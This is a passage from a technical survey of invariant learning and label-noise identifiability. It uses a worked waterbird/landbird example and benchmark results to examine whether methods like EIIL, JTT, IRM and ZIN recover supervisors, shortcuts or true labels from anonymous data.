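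Jo and colleagues get the missing information from a small set of correctly labelled examples from known groups, kept separate from the training file. Their method compares each training example with this set. A sparrow on grass labelled "waterbird" doesn't look much like the set's real waterbirds on land, so it gets a low weight even if its loss is large.

### Which feature looks stable

*Against All Likelihood* (2026) states the idea behind invariant learning in general terms: we recognize something as true "because it is invariant across information channels". In this example, the truth is no more stable across supervisors than the shortcut is, even though supervisors seem like natural channels.

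With "waterbird" coded as 1, the average recorded label for photographs that really show waterbirds is 1 from A and 0.8 from B, a difference of 0.2. For photographs with a water background, it is 0.8 from A and 1 from B, also a difference of 0.2. The paper's argument assumes that each environment is an admissible variation of one learning problem, and a supervisor who answers a different question arguably doesn't provide such a variation. Nobody can tell from an anonymous file whether it includes such a supervisor's labels.

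The splits by error look very different. In the background model's split, the larger group has 400 waterbirds labelled correctly and 30 that B labelled "landbird", for an average of 0.93. All 70 waterbirds in the error set are labelled correctly, for an average of 1, so the difference is 0.07. For photographs with a water background, the difference is 1, the maximum in Proposition 1. In the bird model's split, the difference is large for waterbirds and small for photographs with a water background.

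| Division of the file | Information about the supervisor | Change in average label, given the bird | Change in average label, given the background |
|---|---|---|---|
| By supervisor | 0.88 bits | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| By the background model's errors | 0.08 bits | 0.07 | 1 |
| By the bird model's errors | 0.11 bits | 1 | 0.15 |

A learner that selects stable features would therefore select the bird under the background model's split and the background under the bird model's split. The split by supervisor favors neither feature, although it is the only one that correctly records who labelled what.

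We can check this by solving IRM directly. Kamath, Tangella and colleagues (2021), in *Does Invariant Risk Minimization Capture Invariance?*, use problems with only two binary features, for which the solutions can be worked out exactly. The bird and the background can play the same roles here. Let the labels be +1 and −1, and use squared error as the loss. Suppose the model gives a score of size a in the correct direction when the background matches the bird, and a score b on conflict items, positive when it favours the truth. The practical version of IRM asks for a zero gradient in each environment. With the true supervisors as environments, this means

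A: 0.8(a² − a) + 0.2(b² − b) = 0

B: 0.8(a² − a) + 0.2(b² + b) = 0

Subtracting one equation from the other gives b = 0. The learner given the supervisors' identities predicts the label confidently when bird and background agree, and favours neither label whenever they conflict.

Under the background model's split, the error set requires b² − b = 0, so b is 0 or 1. The solution with the lower total loss has b = 1 and a ≈ 0.82, and it follows the bird on every photograph. Under the bird model's split, the lowest-loss solution follows the background on every conflict item, although it must give the two kinds of bird different scores.

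However, the success of the background model's split depends on the practical version of IRM. The exact condition requires equal expected labels, and under all three divisions the exact solution favours neither label on conflict items. The practical version accepts more predictors. IRM also gives each environment equal weight, so the 14% of photographs in the error set count for half of the loss. Kamath and colleagues show that the difference between the exact and practical versions can also do harm. In one of their examples, the shortcut reversed at test time and the loss was 0.18 for exact IRM, 0.28 for ERM and 0.38 for the practical version.

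### Useful and faithful divisions

A split is faithful if its groups correspond to supervisors, and useful if it helps the next learner find the truth. *ZIN* (2022) describes a good split as one that makes the shortcut unstable, which is a test of usefulness. The background model's split is excellent by that test, even though it carries less than a tenth of the information about supervisors.

Creager and colleagues' experiments with coloured digits contain a real case of this. IRM reached 65.5% test accuracy with the two supplied environments and 68.4% with the inferred ones. The gap is only about as large as the variation between runs, but the inferred environments were clearly no worse. If their reference model had used only colour, and the supplied environments were the same size, the error set would have contained the examples where colour and label disagree, which are 20% of one supplied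 environment and 10% of the other. Knowing whether an example was in the error set would then give 0.014 bits of information about which supplied environment it came from, out of a possible 1.

Theoretical guarantees can make it harder to tell whether inferred groups reflect supervisors or example difficulty. Wang and colleagues prove a bound on a model's worst loss across the groups their method infers, and show that it carries over to the real groups if each real group resembles some inferred one. They measure resemblance by total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. They call the allowed difference ρ, but do not estimate it in their experiments.

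In the bird example, with the supervisors as the real groups, ρ is 0.20 for the background model's split. Splitting the file in half at random would give a better ρ of 0.14. This is possible because the condition lets both supervisors be matched to the same inferred group, and a random half of the file resembles each of them fairly well. A small ρ therefore supports the guarantee but doesn't show that the method has told the supervisors apart.

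### Adding hard photographs

So far the reference models have made no errors. Now suppose that 300 of the 1,000 photographs are so blurred that the bird model guesses at random on them, while A and B label them as before. The blur affects the same proportion of each supervisor's photographs and of the conflict items.

A random guess misses the recorded label half the time, which adds 150 blurred photographs to the error set, 105 labelled by A and 45 by B. The model also disagrees with B's 42 labels on conflict items among the 700 clear photographs. The error set now has 192 photographs, and B's share of them has fallen from 100% to about 45%. Only 51 of the 192 labels are wrong.

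Recall for B rises from 20% to 29%, because random errors also affect some labels B would otherwise have got right. The mutual information falls from 0.11 to 0.02 bits. Even if only 100 photographs were blurred, B's share of the error set would be about 66%.

B is still over-represented, accounting for 45% of the error set but only 30% of the file. But this depends on the blurred photographs being spread evenly between the supervisors.

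### When routing imitates a difference between supervisors

Two new supervisors, C and D, replace A and B. They label 500 photographs each and always report the truth. The file again contains 300 blurred photographs, but C receives 50 of them and D receives 250. The bird model misses 25 of C's labels and 125 of D's.

D's labels make up 83% of the error set, and the split gives about 0.06 bits of information about who labelled what. That is more than three times the figure for A and B with blurred photographs, even though B used a different rule and D did nothing wrong. Someone who later recovered the names might conclude that D was careless. The association between supervisor and error disappears if they compare C and D on blurred and clear photographs separately, because the model misses half of each supervisor's blurred photographs and none of their clear ones.

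The partition matches the supervisors because they received different examples, whether or not they would have labelled the same example differently. This routing confound can also hide a real difference between supervisors, for instance if a careless one gets only easy photographs.

Routing by difficulty is common because it saves money. *Double Triangle Annotation* (Yi, 2026) describes the dominant way of combining people and language models as having the model label everything and people review its low-confidence labels. Yi's own system, for historical French medical directories, has pairs of models read each entry and sends a person the fields on which they disagree. Agreement between models settled more than 85% of 13,595 fields. Human labels are therefore concentrated on the fields that are hard for models.

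*HyPAC* (Zeng, Huang and colleagues, 2026) makes the rule explicit with two thresholds on an uncertainty score. A fast model labels the items below the lower threshold, a slower reasoning model labels those in between, and a person labels those above the upper one. In a file built this way, the uncertainty score determines the supervisor exactly. A reference model that did poorly on the same high-uncertainty items could recover much of the division between supervisors even if every label were correct. Its error set would also contain many labels from people, whom the paper treats as the most accurate source.

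Recording names doesn't remove the confound. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) reports how often four people completed tasks on websites. On their first attempts at the unmodified tasks, success rates ranged from 60% to 89%. The four may not have covered the same combinations of website and difficulty, so the range could reflect their skill, the tasks they were assigned or both. On repeat attempts, the range narrowed to between 74% and 86%.

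When supervisors are named and label some of the same examples, statisticians can estimate the effects of supervisor and example together. *VetScore* (2026) does this for veterinary students and practitioners who rated how harmful claims could be. It uses a Rasch model, which places each claim's potential for harm and each rater's severity on the same scale. A high rating can come from a dangerous claim or a strict rater, and the overlap in ratings helps to separate the two. A file with one anonymous label per example has neither names nor overlap.

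## What can be recovered from inputs and labels alone

If two accounts of how the labels arose predict the same frequency of each label for each kind of photograph, no amount of data with one anonymous label per photograph can show which is correct. A larger dataset would only let a learner measure those frequencies more precisely.

### One frequency, many possible supervisors

Leaving the truth aside for now, the earlier equation for the frequency of a label simplifies to an average over the supervisors:

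p(y | x) = Σₛ p(s | x) p(y | x, s)

Suppose 70% of the photographs of waterbirds on land have the label "waterbird". At least three accounts fit:

| Account | Calculation |
|---|---|
| One supervisor writes "waterbird" 70% of the time | 1 × 0.7 |
| One supervisor labels 70% of these photographs and always writes "waterbird"; another labels the rest and always writes "landbird" | 0.7 × 1 + 0.3 × 0 |
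| Two supervisors share the work equally and write "waterbird" 90% and 50% of the time | 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.5 |

In the worked example, A and B produced the file as the second account describes. A single supervisor who labelled everything and slipped at random on 30% of the conflict items would have produced the same label frequencies as A and B for each kind of photograph. EIIL and JTT would return the same groups in both cases, so the group that contains only B's labels in the first case would contain only random slips in the second.

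One supervisor could in principle have produced any set of label frequencies, so we cannot even tell from the inputs and labels alone whether more than one supervisor labelled the data.

The true labels are just as uncertain. Liu, Cheng and Zhang (2023), in *Identifiability of Label Noise Transition Matrix*, give an example that also uses 70%. If 70% of the labels for some kind of photograph are "waterbird", every photograph of that kind might show a waterbird, with supervisors mislabelling 30% of them. Or 70% might show waterbirds, with supervisors mislabelling 10% of those and 23.3% of the landbirds, since 0.7 × 0.9 + 0.3 × 0.233 ≈ 0.7. About 14% of the labels are wrong in the second case, compared with 30% in the first. The exception is an anchor point, an input whose true label is certain. If someone knows that all photographs of a certain kind show waterbirds, the label frequencies for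 that kind give the error rate directly.

### One dataset, two stable features

EIIL looks for environments that would help a learner find a stable feature. It doesn't try to identify supervisors, so it might succeed even where they can't be recovered. *ZIN* proves that finding such environments is also impossible in general.

Its counterexample has two features, which we can call shape and colour, and a label with two values. The data come from two environments of equal size. In one process, shape determines the label with 25% random error, and colour then agrees with the label 80% of the time in the first environment and 90% in the second. In the other process, colour determines the label with 15% random error, and shape agrees with it 80% and 70% of the time. The probabilities work out as follows:

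| Agrees with the label | Shape stable, env. 1 | Shape stable, env. 2 | Colour stable, env. 1 | Colour stable, env. 2 | Pooled data, both processes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both features | 0.600 | 0.675 | 0.680 | 0.595 | 0.6375 |
| Shape only | 0.150 | 0.075 | 0.120 | 0.105 | 0.1125 |
| Colour only | 0.200 | 0.225 | 0.170 | 0.255 | 0.2125 |
| Neither | 0.050 | 0.025 | 0.030 | 0.045 | 0.0375 |

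A learner that knows which environment each example came from can add up the rows to see which feature agrees with the label equally often in both environments. The last column alone isn't enough to tell, because the two processes give identical pooled data.

The general theorem extends this to any joint distribution of features and labels. With one valuable feature v and one shortcut z, the proof rests on the fact that we can factor a joint probability in any order:

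p(v, z, y) = p(v) p(y | v) p(z | y, v) = p(z) p(y | z) p(v | y, z)

The first order describes a process in which v produces the label, and v and the label together produce z. In the second, z produces the label. Both match the data exactly, so for every process there is another in which a former shortcut is a stable feature. When there are several valuable features, the proof swaps one of them for the shortcut.

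The theorem doesn't make the two processes equally plausible. Anyone who knows about birds can rule out that grass turns a duck into a landbird, but that knowledge doesn't come from the dataset. According to *ZIN*, existing methods work when an assumption they make happens to be correct. EIIL, JTT and Learning from Failure assume that the first model relies heavily on the shortcut, while some clustering methods assume that shortcuts differ more between clusters than stable features do.

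### The same digits with opposite answers

To test this, *ZIN* introduced MCOLOR, a variant of coloured MNIST (CMNIST) in which colour is the stable feature and shape the shortcut. Its pooled training data have the same distribution of shape, colour and label as CMNIST. In each test set, the shortcut agrees with the label in only 10% of examples.

| Method | Receives the true environments | Test accuracy on CMNIST | Test accuracy on MCOLOR |
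|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training (ERM) | No | 14.5% | 80.1% |
| Learning from Failure | No | 21.2% | 74.2% |
| EIIL | No | 67.2% | 17.8% |
| IRM | Yes | 66.4% | 84.7% |

EIIL did as well as IRM on CMNIST without being given the environments, but it did far worse than guessing on MCOLOR. Only IRM did well on both datasets.

The scores suggest that EIIL learned much the same model each time. If errors in shape and colour are independent, a model that follows shape on 89% of the test digits where the two disagree, and colour on the other 11%, would score about 68% on CMNIST and 18% on MCOLOR. The scores for ordinary training likewise fit a single model, one that follows colour on about 93% of those digits. Only the test changed, so neither method had any basis in the training data for behaving differently.

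Pezeshki and colleagues ran XRM followed by Group DRO on four versions of the task, varying both which feature was stable and which agreed with the label more often in training.

| Stable feature | Shortcut | ERM | XRM with Group DRO | Stable feature alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shape, 75% agreement | Colour, 85% | 37% | 71% | 75% |
| Shape, 85% | Colour, 75% | 67% | 82% | 85% |
| Colour, 75% | Shape, 85% | 75% | 40% | 75% |
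| Colour, 85% | Shape, 75% | 85% | 57% | 85% |

XRM did better than ordinary training when the stable feature was shape, the harder of the two to learn, and worse when it was colour. This held regardless of which feature agreed more often with the label. The first and last rows have the same pooled training data, as do the middle two. So nobody could tell from the training data whether to use XRM or ordinary training, which Pezeshki and colleagues accept. They recommend XRM when the model should ignore whatever it learns fastest.

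These scores are harder to interpret than the ones from *ZIN*. By the same arithmetic, ordinary training followed shape on about 40% of the disagreements in the first row and on almost none in the last. The pooled data were the same, so something else must have differed between the runs, perhaps the choice of settings.

### What side information has to provide

In response to its own theorem, *ZIN* adds side information m about each example, such as the time or place of a photograph. The method learns a function e(m) that assigns examples to environments using m alone. It chooses the assignment under which the model's features are least stable, while training the model to avoid unstable features.

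Write H(y | v) for the uncertainty about the label that remains for someone who knows v. The method needs two conditions:

1. H(y | v, e(m)) = H(y | v) for every assignment e that the method could choose.
2. For each shortcut z, at least one assignment makes H(y | z, e(m)) smaller than H(y | z) by some fixed amount.

The first condition ensures that no assignment makes the valuable features look unstable. The second ensures that, for each shortcut, some assignment reveals its instability. *ZIN* proves that the two together are sufficient if the model is flexible enough, every feature adds some information about the label, and a second feature cannot hide a shortcut's instability. Under similar assumptions, both are also necessary, because the method rejects a valuable feature if the first fails and keeps a shortcut if the second fails. The proofs cover choosing from a list of separate features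 and extend to linear mixtures of features, but there is no guarantee for general neural networks.

Corollary 1 in the same paper applies this to methods without side information. It shows that the first condition fails if the assignment can depend on the label, on the input and label together, or on each example's position in the dataset, because in each case the environments could be the labels themselves. Knowing the environment would then reveal the label, leaving no uncertainty for v to account for. The corollary covers EIIL because giving every example its own adjustable weight amounts to using the example's position.

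But the corollary allows some splits computed from inputs and labels to be good. If the reference model on CMNIST uses only colour, its errors are the digits whose colour disagrees with the label. Shape agrees with the label 75% of the time both among these errors and among the other digits, so shape remains a stable feature under this split. The first condition concerns every split the method could produce, and EIIL can produce almost any. Whether it produces a good one depends on the reference model, as MCOLOR showed.

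*ZIN* compared different kinds of side information in a simulation where each example had a position on a square map. The shortcut agreed with the label 99.9% of the time in one half of the map and 80% in the other, while the stable feature agreed 80% of the time everywhere. Accuracy on the worst of four test sets was 77.2% with the relevant coordinate as side information. With the other coordinate, which was unrelated to the shortcut, accuracy was 16.8%, almost the same as the 16.6% from ordinary training. Using the features and labels instead of side information gave 58.9%, compared with 58.7% for EIIL. Splits made from inputs and labels therefore improved accuracy here, but by less than the relevant coordinate did.

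### A supervisor is a cause of the label

*ZIN* rules out using any direct cause or direct effect of the label as side information, because it would carry information about the label beyond what the valuable features provide. A supervisor is a direct cause of the recorded label. When supervisors make mistakes at different rates on the same birds, their names therefore violate this first condition, as well as the condition that IRM needs.

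The names meet the first condition if every supervisor would label any given bird in the same way, as C and D did in the worked example by always reporting the truth. In that case, they meet the second condition only if the background was a better guide to the label in one supervisor's photographs than in the other's, which depends on how the photographs were routed. The names therefore make good environments when the supervisors don't differ as labellers, whereas someone trying to find a biased or careless supervisor is looking for such a difference.

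Pezeshki and colleagues state the same requirement for their inferred environments, that the label must be independent of the environment given the stable feature. They point out that checking this requires knowing the stable feature, which the method is meant to find.

### Several labels on each photograph

The names are more useful to methods that model each supervisor's errors. The standard model dates from 1979, when Dawid and Skene used it to estimate patients' true answers from conflicting records. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues (2019), in *Crowdsourcing via Pairwise Co-occurrences*, set it out in modern terms. Each supervisor j has a confusion matrix pⱼ(y | t), the probability of writing y when the truth is t, and the probability of a set of labels on one item is

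p(y₁, …, y_J) = Σₜ p(t) Πⱼ pⱼ(yⱼ | t)

The model assumes that we know who gave each label, that a supervisor's errors depend only on the example's true label, and that the supervisors' labels are independent given that true label.

Counting the unknowns shows why repeated labels help. With two classes, the unknowns are the proportion of waterbirds and two error rates per supervisor. Two supervisors give five unknowns, but the frequencies of the four possible label pairs provide only three independent numbers. With three supervisors, there are seven unknowns and seven independent numbers. That is enough in principle, although equal counts don't guarantee a unique solution. Kruskal's theorem, from the 1970s, gives conditions under which the solution is unique.

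Liu, Cheng and Zhang use Kruskal's theorem for the harder case in which error rates can differ between inputs. They prove that three labels per input are necessary and sufficient to recover the error rates for that input, if more than one true class is possible for it. The labels must be independent given the input and the true class, share the same error rates, and be informative. With two classes, "informative" means that the probability of the label "waterbird" depends on which bird the photograph shows. The solution is unique except for the names of the classes, because error rates of 80% with the names swapped give the same distribution of labels as error rates of 20%. Assuming that supervisors are right more often than not resolves this ambiguity.

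Two labels per photograph can be too few to determine the labelling rates, even with plenty of data. Suppose half the photographs of some kind show waterbirds, and supervisors write "waterbird" on 90% of those and 50% of the others. Or suppose 80% show waterbirds, and the rates are 80% and 30%. In both cases, a single label is "waterbird" 70% of the time, and both labels in a pair are "waterbird" 53% of the time. With a third label, all three are "waterbird" on 42.7% of photographs in the first case and 41.5% in the second. This difference distinguishes the two cases, but measuring it reliably takes thousands of photographs.

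Nguyen, Do and Carneiro (2023), in *Towards the Identifiability in Noisy Label Learning*, arrive at a stricter number, 2C − 1 labels per item for C classes. This is again three for two classes, but 1,999 for 1,000 classes. The two results differ because Nguyen and colleagues don't require the labels to be informative. Liu, Cheng and Zhang do, in the sense that the label frequencies for one true class must not be a weighted combination of those for other true classes. This requirement is demanding when there are many classes, and Nguyen and colleagues object that it is unclear what an annotator must be able to do to meet it.

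Collecting 1,999 labels per photograph would be too expensive, so Nguyen and colleagues generate the extra ones from the labels of similar items. This assumes that supervisors label similar items similarly. If the measure of similarity depends mostly on the background, a photograph of a duck on grass will get its extra labels from photographs of sparrows on grass. Nguyen and colleagues acknowledge that biased features would make the choice of similar items worse, and they train two models that clean labels for each other to reduce the problem.

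Repeated anonymous labels can reveal the true answers without revealing differences between supervisors. Suppose each photograph gets three labels, each from a supervisor drawn independently from a large pool in which 70% behave like A and 30% like B. On conflict items, each label is correct with probability 0.7, independently of the others. Identical supervisors who each err at random 30% of the time on these items would produce the same distribution of labels. More labels per photograph would not help, because the label frequencies depend only on the average across supervisors. Separating the supervisors requires a key that links each supervisor's labels across photographs.

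All these counts also assume independence. In *Multi-Label Noise Transition Matrix Estimation with Label Correlations*, Li, Xia and colleagues (2023) study a related problem, where one image has several labels such as "fish", "water" and "sky". They show that two noisy labels are not enough to recover the error rates for one of them. Three are enough if the other two are independent given the true value of the first, but not if they are dependent. Labels from three workers who all accept the same language model's suggestion would be strongly dependent in this way.

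Other assumptions can replace the third label. Ibrahim, Kargas and colleagues show that pairs of labels suffice if the supervisors' names are known, each supervisor shares items with several others, and for every class one of those others almost never gives that class's label to an item from another class. Pair frequencies are also easier to estimate than triple frequencies. *Deep Learning from Crowdsourced Labels* (Ibrahim, Nguyen and Fu, 2023) trains a classifier and the confusion matrices together. Its proof doesn't require the supervisors to be independent, but it does require a near-specialist and a near-anchor point for every class. It also assumes that supervisor-item pairs enter the data uniformly at random, which excludes a team that sends only its difficult photographs to the ornithologist.

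When the supervisors are written rules, we know which rule produced each label. *Learning from Multiple Noisy Partial Labelers* (2021) covers rules that only narrow down the possible classes. Its proof requires that the rules can be divided into three sets, two of which must each be informative enough to separate all the classes on its own. The third can be less informative.

### Batches that share a supervisor

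A file might keep its batch numbers after losing the supervisors' names. If each batch came from one supervisor, the batch numbers link photographs that the same supervisor labelled, even if no photograph was labelled twice.

Suppose each batch contains three photographs of waterbirds on land. If A labelled 70% of the batches and B the rest, then 70% have three "waterbird" labels and 30% have three "landbird" labels. A single supervisor who mislabels photographs at random 30% of the time would produce three "waterbird" labels in 34.3% of batches, three "landbird" labels in 2.7%, and a mixture in the remaining 63%. Batches therefore distinguish the two accounts that gave identical files at the start of this section.

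Nguyen and colleagues apply the theorem behind the count of 2C − 1 to several labels on one item, where the hidden quantity is the truth. The theorem also applies when the hidden quantity is the supervisor. With K supervisors, 2K − 1 labels per batch on the same kind of photograph are enough to recover each supervisor's labelling rate and share of the batches. The labels in a batch must be independent given the supervisor, and the supervisor's rate must stay constant, so fatigue would break the assumptions. Two supervisors with the same rate would count as one. If a worker copies some of the answers from a language model, the batch no longer has a single supervisor.

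### Time, place and other metadata

*ZIN* tested its method with several kinds of metadata. For house prices, the metadata was the year of construction. The training houses were built from 1900 to 1950 and the test houses after 1950. The method's mean squared error for the worst test period was 0.48, compared with 0.67 for ordinary training and 1.39 for EIIL. Adding the year to EIIL's data raised its error to 1.42.

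For photographs of celebrities, the task was to predict smiling, and gender was the shortcut. The side information came from other annotations, such as whether the person looked young or wore eyeglasses. With one annotation, the worst test accuracy was 47.6%, the same as for ordinary training. It rose to 63.5% with four and 67.3% with seven, compared with 75.0% for IRM given the gender labels. A third task was to classify land cover in Africa after training on satellite data from elsewhere. Accuracy was 66.1% with location as the side information and 62.5% with climate. *ZIN* attributes the gap to climate partly predicting land cover, which breaks the first condition. EIIL reached 64.8% on this task without side information, so metadata does not always improve accuracy much.

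The right timestamp depends on what someone wants to recover. The time a camera took the photograph may be linked to changes in the background without affecting how anyone labels the bird, so it can help expose a shortcut. The time someone entered the label is a better clue to who was working. It could help reconstruct batches, but if it identifies the supervisor, it breaks the first condition for the same reason the name does.

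### Assuming what kind of rules supervisors follow

The remaining option is to limit which supervisors are possible. Suppose each photograph is described by two numbers, one for how much the bird looks like a waterbird and one for how much of the background is water. Supervisor A answers "waterbird" when the first number is above a threshold, and supervisor B does so when the second is. If photographs are routed at random, 70% to A and 30% to B, the frequency of "waterbird" is 100% where both numbers are high, 70% where only the first is, 30% where only the second is, and 0% where neither is. This is a simple mixture of linear classifiers. A learner that assumes there are two such supervisors can find both thresholds from the jumps in frequency, and the supervisors' shares from the sizes of the jumps. The assumption rules out the single supervisor who makes mistakes only on conflict items,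 because that supervisor doesn't follow a linear rule.

Relaxing the assumptions even slightly brings back some ambiguity. If A labels 75% of the photographs and both supervisors slip at random on 10% of theirs, the four frequencies are 90%, 70%, 30% and 10%. They would be the same if A labelled 60% and never slipped, while B slipped at random on 25% of B's photographs. The thresholds can still be recovered, but not the share of photographs each supervisor labelled.

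Numerical labels carry more information. If two supervisors score photographs from 0 to 100, and each supervisor's scores lie close to a different straight line, the data form a mixture of regressions, and a plot will show both lines wherever they are far enough apart. Nguyen and colleagues note that most mixtures of continuous distributions, including normal ones, have a unique solution, but mixtures of discrete distributions often need further conditions for this.

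Another common restriction is that errors depend only on the true class. Zhang, Niu and Sugiyama (2021), in *Learning Noise Transition Matrix from Only Noisy Labels via Total Variation Regularization*, show that this is not enough, because a model could predict the wrong labels along with the right ones, giving an estimated error rate of zero. Their method favours the solution whose predictions differ most between inputs, and they prove that it converges to the truth if the data contain anchor points for every class and each true class is more likely to receive its own label than any other. But the method recovers one set of error rates for all supervisors together, and B's errors violate the restriction because they depend on the background.

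*Learning Causal Transition Matrix for Instance-dependent Label Noise* (2024) allows errors to depend on the input, but divides the input into a part that determines the true label and a part that contributes to errors. The error rates become identifiable if a learner can recover the second part. In the bird file, that part would include the background, so the learner would first have to know which features of a photograph determine the true label and which only mislead the supervisor.

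## What the inferred groups contain on benchmarks with known groups

Researchers usually test these methods on datasets where someone has already marked the shortcut in each example, which lets them compare the inferred partition with the marked groups. Most of the tests use five datasets:

- Waterbirds places 95% of its training birds on a matching background, while its validation and test images divide each kind of bird evenly between land and water.
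- CelebA has 162,770 training photographs of celebrities' faces, to classify as blond or not blond, and the shortcut is gender, because only about 6% of the blond people are men.
- MultiNLI has 206,175 pairs of sentences, and the task is to decide whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither, with negation words such as "never" as a shortcut to "contradicts".
- CivilComments has 269,038 online comments to classify as toxic or non-toxic, and the shortcut is whether a comment mentions a demographic identity such as a religion.
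- Coloured MNIST asks whether a handwritten digit is below 5, with colour as the shortcut and a quarter of the labels flipped at random.

Each known group combines a recorded label with a property of the input, such as "waterbird" on a land background. The groups don't identify who supplied the label, so these datasets can show whether inferred groups match the examples where a shortcut fails, but not whether they match supervisors. In Waterbirds, the labels follow a fixed list of species, so any inferred groups don't come from supervisors defining "waterbird" differently.

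### JTT's error sets

Liu and colleagues compared JTT's error sets with the known groups, focusing on the group where ordinary training does worst. The last column of the table below is calculated from the other figures.

| Dataset | Worst group | Share of training data | Recall | Precision | Size of error set |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | Waterbirds on land | 1.2% | 87.5% | 19.1% | about 5% of the data |
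| CelebA | Blond men | 0.9% | 94.7% | 9.4% | about 9% |
| MultiNLI | Neutral pairs with negation | 1.0% | 67.1% | 2.2% | about 30% |
| CivilComments | Toxic comments mentioning Christians | 0.9% | 96.9% | 7.8% | about 11% |

The error sets contain most of the worst group, but most of their examples come from other groups. This is partly unavoidable because the error sets are much larger than the worst groups. On Waterbirds, precision would be at most about 22% even if the error set contained every waterbird on land.

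Liu and colleagues also report each group's enrichment, which is how many times more common the group is in the error set than in the training data. Multiplying each group's enrichment by its size gives the approximate make-up of the Waterbirds error set, which has about 257 images.

| Group | Share of training data | Enrichment | Share of error set | Test accuracy of ordinary training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
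| Waterbirds on land | 1% | 15.92 | 19% | 72.6% |
| Landbirds on water | 4% | 6.97 | 27% | 73.3% |
| Waterbirds on water | 22% | 2.40 | 53% | 96.3% |
| Landbirds on land | 73% | 0.02 | 1% | 99.3% |

More than half of the error set is waterbirds on water, which fit the shortcut. Liu and colleagues suggest that the reference model misclassifies them because "waterbird" is the rarer label, at 23% of the training data. The mutual information between whether an image is in the error set and whether it is a conflict item is about 0.06 bits, out of a possible 0.29.

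On CelebA, about three-quarters of the error set is blond women, who also fit the shortcut but have a rare label. Women who are not blond are conflict items, meaning the shortcut predicts the wrong label for them, but their enrichment is only 0.01. Ordinary training classifies 95.1% of them correctly, so they rarely become errors.

A model that relies on a shortcut can still make most of its errors outside the group that the shortcut hurts. *Trained Models Tell Us How to Make Them Robust to Spurious Correlation* (Ghaznavi, Asadollahzadeh and colleagues, 2024) reports the scores that an ordinary model gave to blond people, where a positive score means "blond". The average was −1.0 for men and 6.4 for women, with standard deviations of 7.6 and 6.5. If the scores follow normal distributions, the model misclassifies about 55% of the men and 16% of the women. But the training data contain about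 16 blond women for every blond man, so women would account for more than four-fifths of these errors.

On the two text datasets, the errors match the marked shortcut less closely. On CivilComments, all eight groups of toxic comments have an enrichment of about 8.5, whichever identity they mention, and none of the non-toxic groups exceeds 0.09. The error set is therefore close to the full set of toxic comments. On MultiNLI, the reference model misses about 30% of the training pairs, and even the worst group is only 2.2 times as common among the missed pairs as in the data. Most of these errors must have some other cause, such as difficult sentences or doubtful labels, but we can't tell which from the marked groups.

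### Whether the particular examples matter

The second model still benefits from these mixed error sets. JTT raised worst-group accuracy from 72.6% to 86.7% on Waterbirds, from 47.2% to 81.1% on CelebA, from 67.9% to 72.6% on MultiNLI and from 57.4% to 69.3% on CivilComments. On average, this closed 75% of the gap between ordinary training and Group DRO with known groups. However, Liu and colleagues note that balancing the two labels does about as well as Group DRO on CivilComments.

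To find out what produced the gain on Waterbirds, Liu and colleagues changed the error set and retrained the second model. Replacing every image with a random one from the same group lowered worst-group accuracy by only 0.7 points, to 86.0%. Removing the waterbirds on water lowered it to 80.7%. The proportions of the four groups therefore seem to matter much more than which images represent them. If some images entered the error set because they were unusually hard or mislabelled, those properties contributed little to the gain.

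Accuracy fell more, and substantially, when the replacements only had to agree with the originals on whether the background matched the bird, probably because the balance of waterbirds and landbirds also changed. Liu and colleagues also used the marked groups to find the true conflict items and gave those items extra weight, but this reached only 75.9% on Waterbirds and 57.2% on CelebA, well below JTT. A perfect list of conflict items was less useful than an error set that mixed them with examples of the rare label. This doesn't count against marked groups in general, because Group DRO, which can weight all four groups separately, did better than JTT.

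### EIIL's environments

Creager and colleagues found that EIIL assigned most images of landbirds on water and waterbirds on land to one environment, and most images of birds on matching backgrounds to the other. They show this in a chart of group proportions but don't report precision or recall. Group DRO reached a worst-group accuracy of 78.7% using the two inferred environments and 84.6% using the known groups, compared with 60.3% for ordinary training.

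Ghaznavi and colleagues measured how well EIIL separates the groups, although they applied it to fully trained models and held-out data. Their measure, group shift, is calculated within one class as the difference between the two environments in the minority group's share of examples. A shift of zero means the environments have the same mix of groups, and a shift of 100 points means complete separation.

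| Dataset and class | Group shift |
|---|---|
| Waterbirds, landbirds | 16.6 points |
| Waterbirds, waterbirds | 50.5 |
| CelebA, not blond | 3.6 |
| CelebA, blond | 14.1 |
| MultiNLI, two of the three classes | 1.1 and 1.9 |
| CivilComments, minority class | 0.8 |

For waterbirds, a shift of 50.5 points could mean that about 75% of the waterbirds in one environment are on land and about 25% in the other. On the text datasets, the environments have almost the same mix of marked groups. Ghaznavi and colleagues explain that the marked property predicts the label poorly in these datasets, so it has little effect on the model's outputs, and EIIL uses only those outputs. They report an average shift of 28.7 points for datasets with a strong shortcut. That average includes UrbanCars, an image dataset with several shortcuts, and appears to omit the non-blond class of CelebA.

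Good test accuracy doesn't always mean that a method has found the right groups. On coloured MNIST, a perfect classifier of shapes could score only 75%, because a quarter of the labels are flipped in the test set as well as in training. Creager and colleagues found that Learning from Failure, with its default setting, scored 90.0% on the test set and 15.0% on the training set. It had learned to predict the opposite of what the colour suggested, which worked on the test set because the relation between colour and label is reversed there. EIIL's test accuracy of 68.4%, compared with 65.5% for IRM with the supplied environments, is more convincing because its training accuracy of 73.7% was also close to what shape allows.

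### The label-noise dial

In coloured MNIST, the share of flipped labels controls which feature the reference model learns. Above 20% label noise, the model learns colour, and EIIL did at least as well as IRM. Below 10%, the model learns shape, and EIIL failed. Between 10% and 20%, EIIL did better than ordinary training but worse than IRM.

The noise level also changes what the error set contains. At 25% noise, a reference model that uses only colour gets 15% of the recorded labels wrong. Colour was assigned according to the recorded label, flipped or not, so a quarter of these errors have flipped labels, the same share as in the whole dataset. The other three-quarters are correctly labelled items whose colour conflicts with their label.

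At 5% noise, a reference model that recognizes every shape makes errors only on examples whose labels were randomly flipped. Colour agrees with the recorded label 85% of the time both among these errors and among the other examples, so an invariant learner will keep the colour shortcut and reject shape, the true feature, as with the bird model's split in the worked example.

Creager and colleagues found the same dependence in a regression problem, using hand-built reference models that mixed a true cause with a shortcut. EIIL recovered the right relation only when the reference model relied mostly on the shortcut.

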